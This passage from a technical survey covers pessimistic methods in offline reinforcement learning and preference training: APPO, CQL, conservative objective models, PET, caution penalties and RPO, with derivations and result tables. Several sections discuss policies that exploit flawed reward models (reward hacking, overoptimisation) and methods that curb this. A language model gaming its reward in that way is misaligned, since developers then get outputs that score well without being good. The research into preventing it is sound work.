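Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a method that runs on neural networks. Their algorithm, APPO, first fits an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons. During policy training, a second reward function $r$ tries to make the policy look worse than the recorded behaviour, but pays for disagreeing with $\hat r$:

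$$\min_r\;\Big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{data}})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\{r(\tau_0)-r(\tau_1)\}-\{\hat r(\tau_0)-\hat r(\tau_1)\}\big|\Big]$$

Here $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are two recorded trajectories. The penalty compares differences in reward, so adding a constant to either reward function has no effect. It also needs no preference labels, which lets APPO use trajectories that nobody has compared.

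The short proof from the start of this section still works if we allow for error in $\hat r$. If the optimisation is exact, the policy can fall below the recorded behaviour by at most $\lambda$ times the average error of $\hat r$ on such differences. With $\lambda=5$ and an average error of 0.02, the largest possible shortfall is 0.1. Kang and Oh's own theorem is about matching the best policy, and it requires $\lambda$ to exceed a measure of how poorly the data cover that policy. Poor coverage therefore requires a large $\lambda$, which weakens the protection against falling below the recorded behaviour.

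To avoid running the policy in the real environment, APPO trains a value function $f$ directly and computes the reward that it implies, $f(x,y)-\gamma f(x',\pi)$. This increases the need for unlabelled data. According to the theory, halving the shortfall from the best policy takes four times as many comparisons with either APPO or FREEHAND, but sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories with APPO, compared with four times as many with FREEHAND.

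Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons each. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. The strongest baseline, which they call MR, used the same reward model with a standard offline algorithm. The table gives percentage success rates with 1,000 comparisons. The middle column shows results for the standard algorithm trained on the true reward.

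| Task | MR | Standard algorithm with the true reward | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 0.5 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Turn a dial | 69.4 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Sweep an object | 87.5 | 98.3 | 17.4 |
| Average of eight tasks | 50.8 | 86.1 | 56.1 |

Across all sixteen combinations of task and dataset size, APPO averaged 55.0% and MR 50.0%, and each scored higher in eight. APPO's higher average comes largely from the two button tasks, where MR almost always failed, while MR was far better at sweeping. These results support Kang and Oh's claim that APPO performs about as well as existing methods, but they don't show that relative pessimism is generally better in practice. Kang and Oh used a single pessimism setting for APPO throughout, and a wide range of values worked on the tasks where they varied it.

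The experiments supporting ATAC, ARMOR and APPO all use simulated robots. Training a language model this way would require the same alternation between a policy and an adversary, but with much more computation. RPO replaces this alternation with a single loss, and PET moves the adversarial part into reward model training.

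## Training the scoring model to favour reference outputs

A distance penalty leaves inflated scores unchanged and penalises the policy for moving away from reference behaviour to reach them. A developer can also correct the scores by training the scoring model to give lower scores to outputs the optimised policy tends to produce and higher scores to reference outputs, while still fitting the data. ATAC trains its critic this way in a game with the policy, and other methods do so in ways that work with an ordinary optimiser.

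### Conservative Q-learning

The best-known method of this kind is conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed for tasks with several steps. To estimate how good a policy $\pi$ is, CQL repeatedly refits the value function $Q$ by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[Q(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[Q(x,y)]\Big)+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(Q(x,y)-T(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

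The first average lowers the values of the policy's actions, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. The squared term keeps $Q$ close to a target $T$, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the previous version of $Q$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how conservative $Q$ is. ATAC's critic minimises the same terms, with $\omega=1/(2\alpha)$, but doesn't hold the target fixed.

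If there are few enough states and actions to list in a table, we can solve for each entry by setting the derivative to zero:

$$Q(x,y)=T(x,y)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)$$

An action loses value if the policy takes it more often than it appears in the data, and gains value if the policy takes it less often. Suppose that 80% of the records for a state contain action A and 20% contain action B, and the policy takes each action half the time. With $\alpha=1$, one update changes the values as follows.

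| | A | B | Policy's average | Recorded behaviour's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering term only | −0.63 | −2.50 | −1.56 | −1.00 |
| Lowering and raising terms | +0.38 | −1.50 | −0.56 | 0 |

The lowering term alone makes every action's value too low, even for actions well covered by the data. The raising term adds $\alpha$ back to each action's value. In the example, this reduces the underestimate of the policy's value from 1.56 to 0.56, and the underestimate disappears for a policy that repeats the recorded behaviour. Over many steps, the reduction adds up to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\alpha$ when $\gamma=0.95$.

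In exchange, the estimate is no longer a lower bound for each action, since A's value is now 0.38 too high. The policy's average value still can't be too high, because the average correction is

$$-\alpha\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is never positive. To judge a policy we only need its average. The sum is the chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy, so in this simple case CQL amounts to a distance penalty inside the value function. With a finite dataset the targets contain errors too, and $\alpha$ has to be large enough to outweigh them. The $\alpha$ that the theory requires shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records for a state.

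### Raising outputs from another source

Kumar and colleagues prove that the lower bound holds for every policy only if the actions whose scores are raised come from the behaviour policy. The records and the trusted outputs may come from different sources, as when a company has preference data on chatbot answers but trusts human writers more. The company might naturally raise the scores of the human answers, but the bound would then not be guaranteed for every policy.

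Suppose again that the data contain A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, but the reference always gives B, and training raises B alone. For a policy that gives A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, the average correction with $\alpha=1$ is

$$-\left(0.4\cdot\frac{0.4-0}{0.8}+0.6\cdot\frac{0.6-1}{0.2}\right)=+1.0$$

so this policy looks better than it is. The same arithmetic raises the reference's own estimated value by 2, though, which means that the policy's lead over the reference is still too low, by 1. That is true for any reference. If $\pi_{\text{base}}$ supplies the raised outputs in a one-step problem, the estimated lead of $\pi$ over it is too low by $\alpha\sum_y(\pi-\pi_{\text{base}})^2/\pi_{\text{data}}$. A developer who raises outputs from outside the dataset should therefore look at the lead over the reference, as in relative pessimism, and not at the policy's score by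 itself.

### How CQL performs

When CQL trains a policy, it usually replaces the first average in the loss with $\log\sum_y e^{Q(x,y)}$, which depends mostly on the highest estimates. If three actions have estimates of 5, 2 and 1, the first receives about 94% of the downward push. Kumar and colleagues added this to existing algorithms with only about 20 extra lines of code.

They also compared each trained policy's predicted value with the return it earned in the simulator, to check whether the estimates really were too low. The table gives the predicted value minus the true value for three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

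| Dataset | CQL | Lowering term only | BEAR | Lowest of 20 value functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained and expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |
| Records of training | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
| Half-trained | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |

BEAR keeps the policy close to the recorded actions but doesn't correct the value function, and it overestimated values on all three datasets. Training 20 value functions and taking the lowest prediction, a common safeguard, did far worse. CQL's estimates were too low, as the theory predicts, but they were closer to the truth than the other estimates that were too low. The theory doesn't fully cover neural networks.

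CQL scored about the same as the best earlier methods on datasets from a single policy. It did much better than the other methods on mixtures of random and expert behaviour, where it scored between 91 and 111 on three robots and no other method scored above 53. CQL beat imitation on all four datasets of human demonstrations with a simulated hand, but it scored below 10 on three of them, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

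CQL still depends on how common good behaviour is in the data. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) mixed random and expert records for two robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. The formula above suggests one reason. If both kinds of behaviour occur in the same state, the penalty for always taking the expert's action is $\alpha$ when half the records are expert ones, but $9\alpha$ when a tenth are. Their remedy multiplies the raising term by $1+\delta(x)$, where $\delta(x)$ is the policy's chi-squared divergence in that state, capped at a limit. In the tabular case, this lets the policy move a fixed distance from the data before any penalty applies.

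### Conservative objective models

The same idea works without states or later rewards. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies it to design problems, where an engineer has a list of tested designs with their measured scores and wants a better design without further tests. Its examples include proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials.

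During training, their method looks for untested designs that the model overrates. It takes a design from the dataset and changes it in 50 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the current model's prediction. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the resulting designs and $s$ is the measured score of a recorded design $y$, the model $f$ minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[f(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}[f(y)]\Big)+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,s)\sim D}\big[(f(y)-s)^2\big]$$

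The recorded designs play the part of reference outputs. Raising them keeps the model from underrating designs that engineers have already tested.

After training, the optimiser starts from the best recorded design and again takes 50 steps. Trabucco and colleagues keep the two step counts equal so that the final search stays in the region where training has corrected the model. The algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ automatically until the average prediction for the altered designs exceeds that for the recorded ones by no more than a limit $\tau$. With rescaled scores, a limit of 0.5 worked for all the continuous problems and 2.0 for all the discrete ones, which is convenient when no data beyond the dataset is available. The method came first on four of seven tasks and outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall.

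### How PET trains a pessimistic reward model

Language models need another way to find overrated outputs, since small numerical steps away from one answer rarely lead to another readable one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and a supervised fine-tuned model. It then trains the reward model further by solving

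$$\min_r\Big[V_r\big(\pi_n^r\big)-V_r(\pi_{\text{base}})+\beta\,\ell_D(r)\Big]$$

where $\pi_n^r$ is best-of-$n$ sampling with reward model $r$, and $\ell_D(r)$ is the average negative log-probability that $r$ gives to the recorded choices.

For each prompt in a batch, the algorithm samples 64 answers from the fine-tuned model and picks the one that the reward model currently scores highest. It also samples one reference answer from the fine-tuned model at a low temperature, which makes the model stick to its most probable words. The loss is the score of the picked answer, minus the score of the reference answer, plus ten times the preference loss on a batch of comparisons. The process repeats after each small update of the reward model, so the picked answers change as their scores fall.

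Zhan and colleagues had proposed nearly the same objective without testing it. The difficulty was that the policy needed more training after each change to the reward model. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids this by picking the answer with the highest score under $r$ from a set of 64. That choice is already the best available from the set under the current reward model, so only the reward model needs training.

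Without the subtraction, the reward model could reduce the objective forever by lowering all its scores equally, which leaves the preference loss unchanged.

A simplified case shows how far PET lowers scores. Suppose that a share $s$ of the comparisons are between the kind of answer that best-of-$n$ sampling picks and the kind that the reference gives, and that people prefer the first kind with probability $p$. If the reward model can set the gap between the two kinds freely, the objective is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring the first kind is

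$$p-\frac{1}{\beta s}$$

With $\beta=10$ and $s=1$, a true preference of 80% becomes a predicted 70%, while a slight true preference of 55% becomes 45%, so the reference now has the higher score. If only a fifth of the comparisons are of this kind, the reduction grows from 10 to 50 percentage points. When $\beta s p$ is 1 or less, the formula gives no positive probability, and the score of the picked answers keeps falling until the sampling picks a different kind. PET is therefore most pessimistic where the comparisons provide the least information. In a real network the scores of similar answers move together, and Xu and colleagues trained for only one pass at a very low learning rate, so the actual changes would be smaller.

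### PET's results

Xu and colleagues tested PET mainly on TL;DR, using 1-billion-parameter models for both the policy and the reward. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The fine-tuned model won 25.6% of these comparisons.

The reward models were first used to select among sampled answers, with no policy training. The table gives the percentage of wins against the human summaries.

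| Samples per prompt | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 28.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |
| PET's reward model | 38.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 |

PET's reward model did better than the ordinary reward model at every sample size, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points with 16 samples to 2.6 with 128. The ordinary model kept improving or held steady as the number of samples grew, so in this range PET helped by selecting better samples rather than by preventing a collapse.

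The collapse appeared when they trained the policy with PPO, a standard algorithm that samples answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

| Reward model | Wins with KL penalty | KL divergence | Wins without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while training on PET's reward gave the best result of the four. The policy trained on PET's reward had moved very far from its reference, which shows that a large KL divergence alone doesn't make summaries bad.

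But the lead over ordinary PPO with a KL penalty is narrow. Xu and colleagues ran the main comparison with two random seeds, and the table gives the averages. The second column is for IMDB, where the model continues a film review and a classifier estimates the probability that the result is positive. The same classifier produced the preference labels, so its score is the true reward on this task.

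| Method | Wins against human summaries | Positive sentiment on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.5 ± 1.3 | 95.0 ± 0.0 |
| χPO | 38.2 ± 1.0 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| RPO | 33.6 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.4 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.5 ± 0.3 | 92.0 ± 0.2 |
| PET, then PPO without penalty | 41.4 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 2.2 |

PET's first run on IMDB scored 98.3, well ahead of DPO, but its two runs averaged 96.1, so the second scored about 93.9, behind DPO. When the judge compared summaries from two methods directly, PET's won 57.2% of the time against PPO with a KL penalty but only 51.2% against DPO. PET therefore did better against PPO in the direct comparison than the gap of 0.9 points suggests. Two runs of a very small model are still not enough to rank these methods.

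### Whether regularisation becomes unnecessary

Xu and colleagues conclude that a policy can maximise PET's reward without any regularisation. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that the last stage of training didn't need a KL penalty on these two tasks. The reference had already shaped the reward, because PET raised the scores of the fine-tuned model's typical answers and lowered those of the best-scoring answers the same model could produce. All the runs used the same kind of reference, so they don't show how much PET depends on the reference's quality.

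The theory also does not explain why training without a penalty worked. PET's theorem covers only policies that use best-of-$n$ sampling. With 64 samples, such a policy can have a KL divergence of at most $\log 64-63/64$, or about 3.2, from the model it samples from. The PPO policy reached 114, which took it far beyond the answers whose scores PET had directly corrected. Trabucco and colleagues had made the final search as long as the search during training to avoid this mismatch. The corrections evidently carried over to more distant summaries in this case, but a larger model or a longer run might lead to summaries with scoring errors that never appeared in the 64 samples.

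The drop from 40.8% to 36.0% when PPO used both PET's reward and a KL penalty suggests that the two together can be too conservative. Xu and colleagues list only one KL weight, 0.05, so a lighter penalty might have caused a smaller drop. They also measured only summary quality and review sentiment, so their results don't show whether a policy at a divergence of 114 could still translate or write code. This matters for chatbots because a KL penalty also protects skills that the reward doesn't measure.

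*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained using reward models that had been trained against adversarial inputs. The resulting policies stayed closer to the original model than those trained with the ordinary reward model, and a judge preferred them. The most strongly trained reward model fitted held-out data worse than the ordinary one but still produced better policies. A developer who picks a reward model only by its accuracy on held-out comparisons could therefore reject a more robust one.

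PET corrects the reward model before policy training starts, but new faults can emerge later. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, address these during training, without reference outputs. A language model periodically reads the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for bad patterns that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies the penalties to each new answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could run longer and ended with better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the bad patterns already found, so correcting a reward model once may not be enough for a long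 training run.

### Matching a demonstration's score

Rita and colleagues' calibration method rewards an answer for matching a human demonstration's score and leaves the reward model itself unchanged. It helped most where the plain reward was easy to exploit. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model earned reward for text to which another language model assigned high probability. When trained to maximise this reward, it wrote unnatural, repetitive sentences. With calibration, its average reward came within 1% of that of human text, and it held up on passages much longer than those used in training. In a second experiment, the model continued film reviews and earned reward from a sentiment classifier. Maximising the reward without a KL penalty gave almost perfect sentiment, but a judge rated the text close to 0 for naturalness. Calibration produced text about as natural as imitation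 did, and produced positive reviews more often than imitation.

Rita and colleagues' results on TL;DR summaries show what the method misses.

| Training | Average reward | Length in tokens | Judged verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Human demonstrations) | 4.14 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Imitation | 0.03 | 44 | 0.74 |
| Maximise reward, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.84 |
| Match reward | 4.17 | 138 | 0.87 |
| Match reward and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.40 |
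| Maximise reward minus a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 0.44 |

Matching the reward alone produced summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations, because a long summary can score the same as a short one. These summaries were even longer than those from plain maximisation, which did little visible harm on this task. Adding a target for length solved the problem. A length penalty worked nearly as well, but Rita and colleagues had to search for its weight, whereas they could take both targets directly from the demonstrations.

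The method therefore ties the policy to its references only in the qualities the developer has chosen to measure. For example, the developer has to notice that length is a problem before adding a target for it. Each training prompt also needs its own demonstration, so the method can't use large sets of prompts without demonstrations unless another model can predict a demonstration's score.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

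Reference outputs can also show which answers the reward model is likely to judge well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, from 2025, gives a version that follows directly from pessimism. The derivation in that paper treats the reward as a weighted sum of features $h(x,y)$ that the reward model computes from an answer. It then allows for every set of weights that nearly agrees with the fitted one on the fine-tuned model's answers. The lowest reward that any of them gives is

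$$\hat r(x,y)-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h(x,y)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,h(x,y)}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary across the fine-tuned model's answers and $B$ sets how much disagreement to allow. A feature value of 1 costs $0.5\sqrt B$ if that feature usually varies with a standard deviation of 2, but $5\sqrt B$ if its standard deviation is 0.2. The penalty is therefore largest for answers with features that the reference answers rarely show.

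Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity with a second network. In reinforcement learning, "curiosity" methods reward an agent for reaching states that a network predicts badly, since bad predictions suggest that the states are new. Yu and colleagues reverse this and subtract the prediction error from the reward, which they call caution. They train a small network $P$ to reproduce the features $h$ from one layer of the reward model, using ordinary answers sampled from the starting model. Best-of-$n$ sampling then chooses the answer with the highest value of

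$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big\|P(x,y)-h(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Training the predictor takes only prompts and samples, with no human labels and no check on whether the answers are correct.

They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of problems with definite answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH-500 harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard various reasoning tasks. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K's training problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

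| Problems | Reward alone, best number of samples | Reward alone, 512 samples | Reward and caution, 512 samples | Caution alone, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, taking more samples eventually made the chosen answers worse. Caution prevented most of this decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with caution, so caution could limit the damage from a bad reward model but could not make its scores useful.

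The choice of features mattered. When the predictor instead learned to reproduce the output of a random network, as in some curiosity methods, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples never rose above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. A more powerful predictor did not help either. Yu and colleagues found that it reproduced the features more closely, but also predicted unusual answers too well, which made them harder to detect.

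Some of the gain from caution may come from choosing answers in the usual format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. The answer did not give the final number in the format the instructions required, though most of the starting model's answers would have. Caution favours whatever is typical of the starting model, so it would also favour common mistakes and penalise correct but unusual solutions.

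## Adding an imitation loss to preference optimisation

DPO has no separate scoring model to correct, because the policy's own log-probabilities serve as its scores. A developer can still bring reference outputs into the training by adding an imitation loss with some weight $w$:

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+w\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{im}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

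The imitation loss is small when the policy gives the reference outputs high probability. Developers first added it because DPO often makes the preferred answers less probable. Later theory showed that adding this loss is also a form of relative pessimism.

### How preferred answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. If training makes the preferred answer ten times less probable and the rejected answer a thousand times less probable, the gap grows by $\log 100$, about 4.6, and the loss falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that, in practice, the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers both drop sharply after DPO. The lost probability goes to other answers, which no annotator compared.

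In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider the case where each answer appears in only one comparison and the model can adjust each answer's probability separately. They prove that a policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives the rejected answers no probability and each preferred answer any probability above zero, however small. The value of $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but not which policies minimise the loss. Real training comes close to the conditions of the proof, since a typical dataset has one or a few judgements per pair and the model has billions of parameters.

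To see where the probability goes, they study a model that writes each word independently of the others. For example, such a model might have a vocabulary of three words, all equally likely initially, and an annotator might prefer "very helpful" to "very rude". DPO raises the log-weight of "helpful", lowers that of "rude" by the same amount, and leaves that of "very" unchanged because both answers contain it.

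| Answer | At the start | After a change of 1 | After a change of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very helpful" (preferred) | 11% | 16% | 4.5% |
| "very rude" (rejected) | 11% | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| "helpful helpful" (never compared) | 11% | 44% | 90% |

The preferred answer gains probability at first, then loses it to a phrase that nobody would write. Fisch and colleagues prove that in such a model, an upper limit on the preferred answer's probability falls with every training step, and falls faster when the two answers are similar.

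Larger models take context into account, and their drops in probability are more concentrated in particular tokens (words or word fragments). Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest drop in each answer was typically about 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less probable. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one such token can cause most of the drop. Im and colleagues argue that these concentrated drops explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the probability of preferred answers. A falling probability is therefore a reason to inspect the model's outputs, but it doesn't prove that they have got worse.

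### One comparison and three answers

Liu and colleagues, who developed regularised preference optimisation (RPO), illustrate the problem with three answers to a single prompt. Their true rewards are 1 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The dataset contains one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. Because the starting model gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability, the DPO loss simplifies to

$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

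This reaches its minimum of zero whenever $\pi(b)=0$ and $\pi(a)>0$. It doesn't contain $\pi(c)$ at all.

| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | DPO loss | Imitation loss on $a$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| RPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second policy achieves the lowest possible DPO loss but is worse than the starting model, because half of its answers are $c$. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) uses the same construction with 80% of the probability on the unseen answer. Adding an imitation loss on $a$, with any positive weight, leaves only one minimum, where the policy always gives $a$.

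The DPO loss permits the outcome in the example, but training does not necessarily produce it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, gradient descent would raise $a$'s score, lower $b$'s and leave $c$'s unchanged, so $a$ would become the most probable answer even without an imitation loss. The danger arises when answers share parameters, as in the three-word model.

An imitation loss also makes the policy depend more on the label being right. If the true rewards of $a$ and $b$ are 1 and 0.5, the Bradley-Terry model implies that an annotator would choose $b$ about 38% of the time. In those cases, RPO would produce a policy that always gives $b$, and its true value would be 0.5, below the starting model's 0.675.

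### From a worst-case reward to an imitation loss

RPO begins with relative pessimism, in a form that includes a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{base}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\ell_D(r)\Big\}$$

As in PET, $\ell_D(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the recorded choices. A larger $\eta$ makes the objective more pessimistic, because the reward function can fit those choices less well if doing so reduces the policy's lead. Apart from the KL penalty, the objective is almost the same as Zhan and colleagues'.

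Solving the max-min problem directly would require searching again for the worst reward function each time the policy changes. Liu and colleagues avoid this by swapping the minimum and the maximum, so the task becomes finding the reward function under which even the best policy gains little.

Exchanging the order in which the policy and the reward function are chosen is not always valid. Suppose there are two answers and two equally plausible reward functions, one giving the answers 1 and 0, the other 0 and 1. If the policy is chosen first, it should give each answer half the time, which earns 0.5 under either function. If the reward function is chosen first, the policy can always give the answer that scores 1. The two orders lead to the same reward only if the candidate reward functions also include the average of the two, which gives both answers 0.5, so no policy can earn more than 0.5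 under it.

Liu and colleagues assume that the candidate reward functions form a compact set (roughly, closed and bounded) that behaves as though it contained every average of its members. Linear reward models with bounded weights satisfy this condition, but networks of a fixed size generally do not, because the average of two such networks is usually not another network of that size. For language models, the equivalence is therefore best treated as an approximation.

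The KL penalty also ensures that each reward function has exactly one best policy. Under the stated condition, the best policy for the minimising reward function also solves the original problem. Without the penalty, when both answers score 0.5, every policy earns the same, so the exchanged problem could return a policy that always gives the first answer. That policy would earn nothing if the true rewards were 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second.

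After the exchange, the maximum over policies has the closed form used in deriving DPO. The best policy for $r$ is $\pi_r=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z_r$, and it earns an average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ after the KL penalty. What remains is a problem in the reward function alone:

$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)\big]+\ell_D(r)\Big\}$$

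DPO's substitution for the reward cancels the term that nobody can compute:

$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_r(y\mid x)$$

The first term on the right is a constant. Writing the trained policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi_r$ turns $\ell_D$ into the DPO loss and gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\pi)=\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

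The adversary has disappeared, and the comparison policy has become the imitation target.

The substitution also shows why imitation acts as pessimism. Averaged over reference outputs, $\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)$ is the improvement over the references that $r$ predicts for its own best policy, after the KL penalty. This predicted improvement is large only if the best policy gives the reference outputs much less probability than the starting model did. With $\beta=0.1$, making them 20 times less probable corresponds to a predicted improvement of 0.3. The imitation loss therefore discourages reward functions that predict large improvements over the references, unless the comparisons support those predictions.

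Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached the same loss independently. They fix the undetermined constant in the reward by requiring the average reward of a chosen "calibration policy" to be zero, then penalise reward functions under which the best policy would earn a high reward. When developers can collect new comparisons during training, the method instead rewards high estimates and pushes the policy away from the calibration policy's answers to encourage exploration. They tested the offline version with three open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It performed consistently well against DPO and another preference method, IPO, and avoided overoptimisation.

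Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with an imitation loss also fails in the problem they built to show DPO's slow learning. Their construction restricts the candidate reward functions, so it might not meet the condition for exchanging the minimum and the maximum.

### How the gradient changes

The table shows how strongly a training step pushes each log-probability for one pair whose preferred answer is also the imitation target. Here $s$ is the probability that the policy's implied rewards currently assign to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair.

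| Loss | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $+\beta s$ | $-\beta s$ |
| RPO | $+\beta(s+\eta)$ | $-\beta s$ |

DPO pushes the two answers equally hard in opposite directions, whatever the value of $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ only scales both pushes and alters how quickly $s$ shrinks. The imitation loss adds only to the push on the preferred answer, so it changes the direction of the step as well as its size.

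Liu and colleagues used $\eta=0.005$. At the start of training, this makes the push on the preferred answer only 1% stronger than the push on the rejected one. Once $s$ has fallen to 0.005, the push on the preferred answer is twice as strong. The imitation loss therefore matters mostly for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, where DPO's own push has faded.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) treats the fixed imitation weight as a weakness. DPO's gradient shrinks during training, so a weight large enough to fully correct DPO eventually dominates the updates. The policy may then overfit the preferred answers and move away from the reference model, which DPO was meant to prevent. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) find a related problem in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the KL term becomes a constant and does not limit the updates. Lowering the learning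 rate raised win rates on instruction-following tasks by up to 6 percentage points. An imitation loss therefore ties the policy to the reference outputs but does not keep it near the starting model, and RPO still needs DPO's KL penalty for that.

### The Zephyr experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of two published chatbots, Zephyr-7B-beta and Zephyr-7B-gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters. The first used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and the second used a mixed dataset of about 7,000 comparisons. They used the preferred answers as the imitation target and kept every setting shared with DPO the same. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are win rates against a version of GPT-4.

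| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, starting model | 5.09 | 7.19% | 4.69% |
| Beta, DPO | 7.28 | 21.15% | 17.27% |
| Beta, RPO | 7.38 | 23.28% | 21.01% |
| Gemma, starting model | 7.27 | 8.35% | 4.61% |
| Gemma, DPO | 7.69 | 15.36% | 13.69% |
| Gemma, RPO | 7.92 | 15.51% | 13.85% |

RPO scored highest on every measure, but DPO alone accounted for most of the improvement over the starting model. For the gemma model, RPO added less than 0.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56.0% of comparisons for beta and 54.0% for gemma. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the margin of error is about eight points, too wide to rule out a tie for either model. The settings list a single random seed.

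The loss was meant to correct the low log-probabilities of preferred answers under DPO. The clearest result was that these log-probabilities were noticeably higher under RPO throughout training. Liu and colleagues also report gains on mathematics, reasoning and coding tests.

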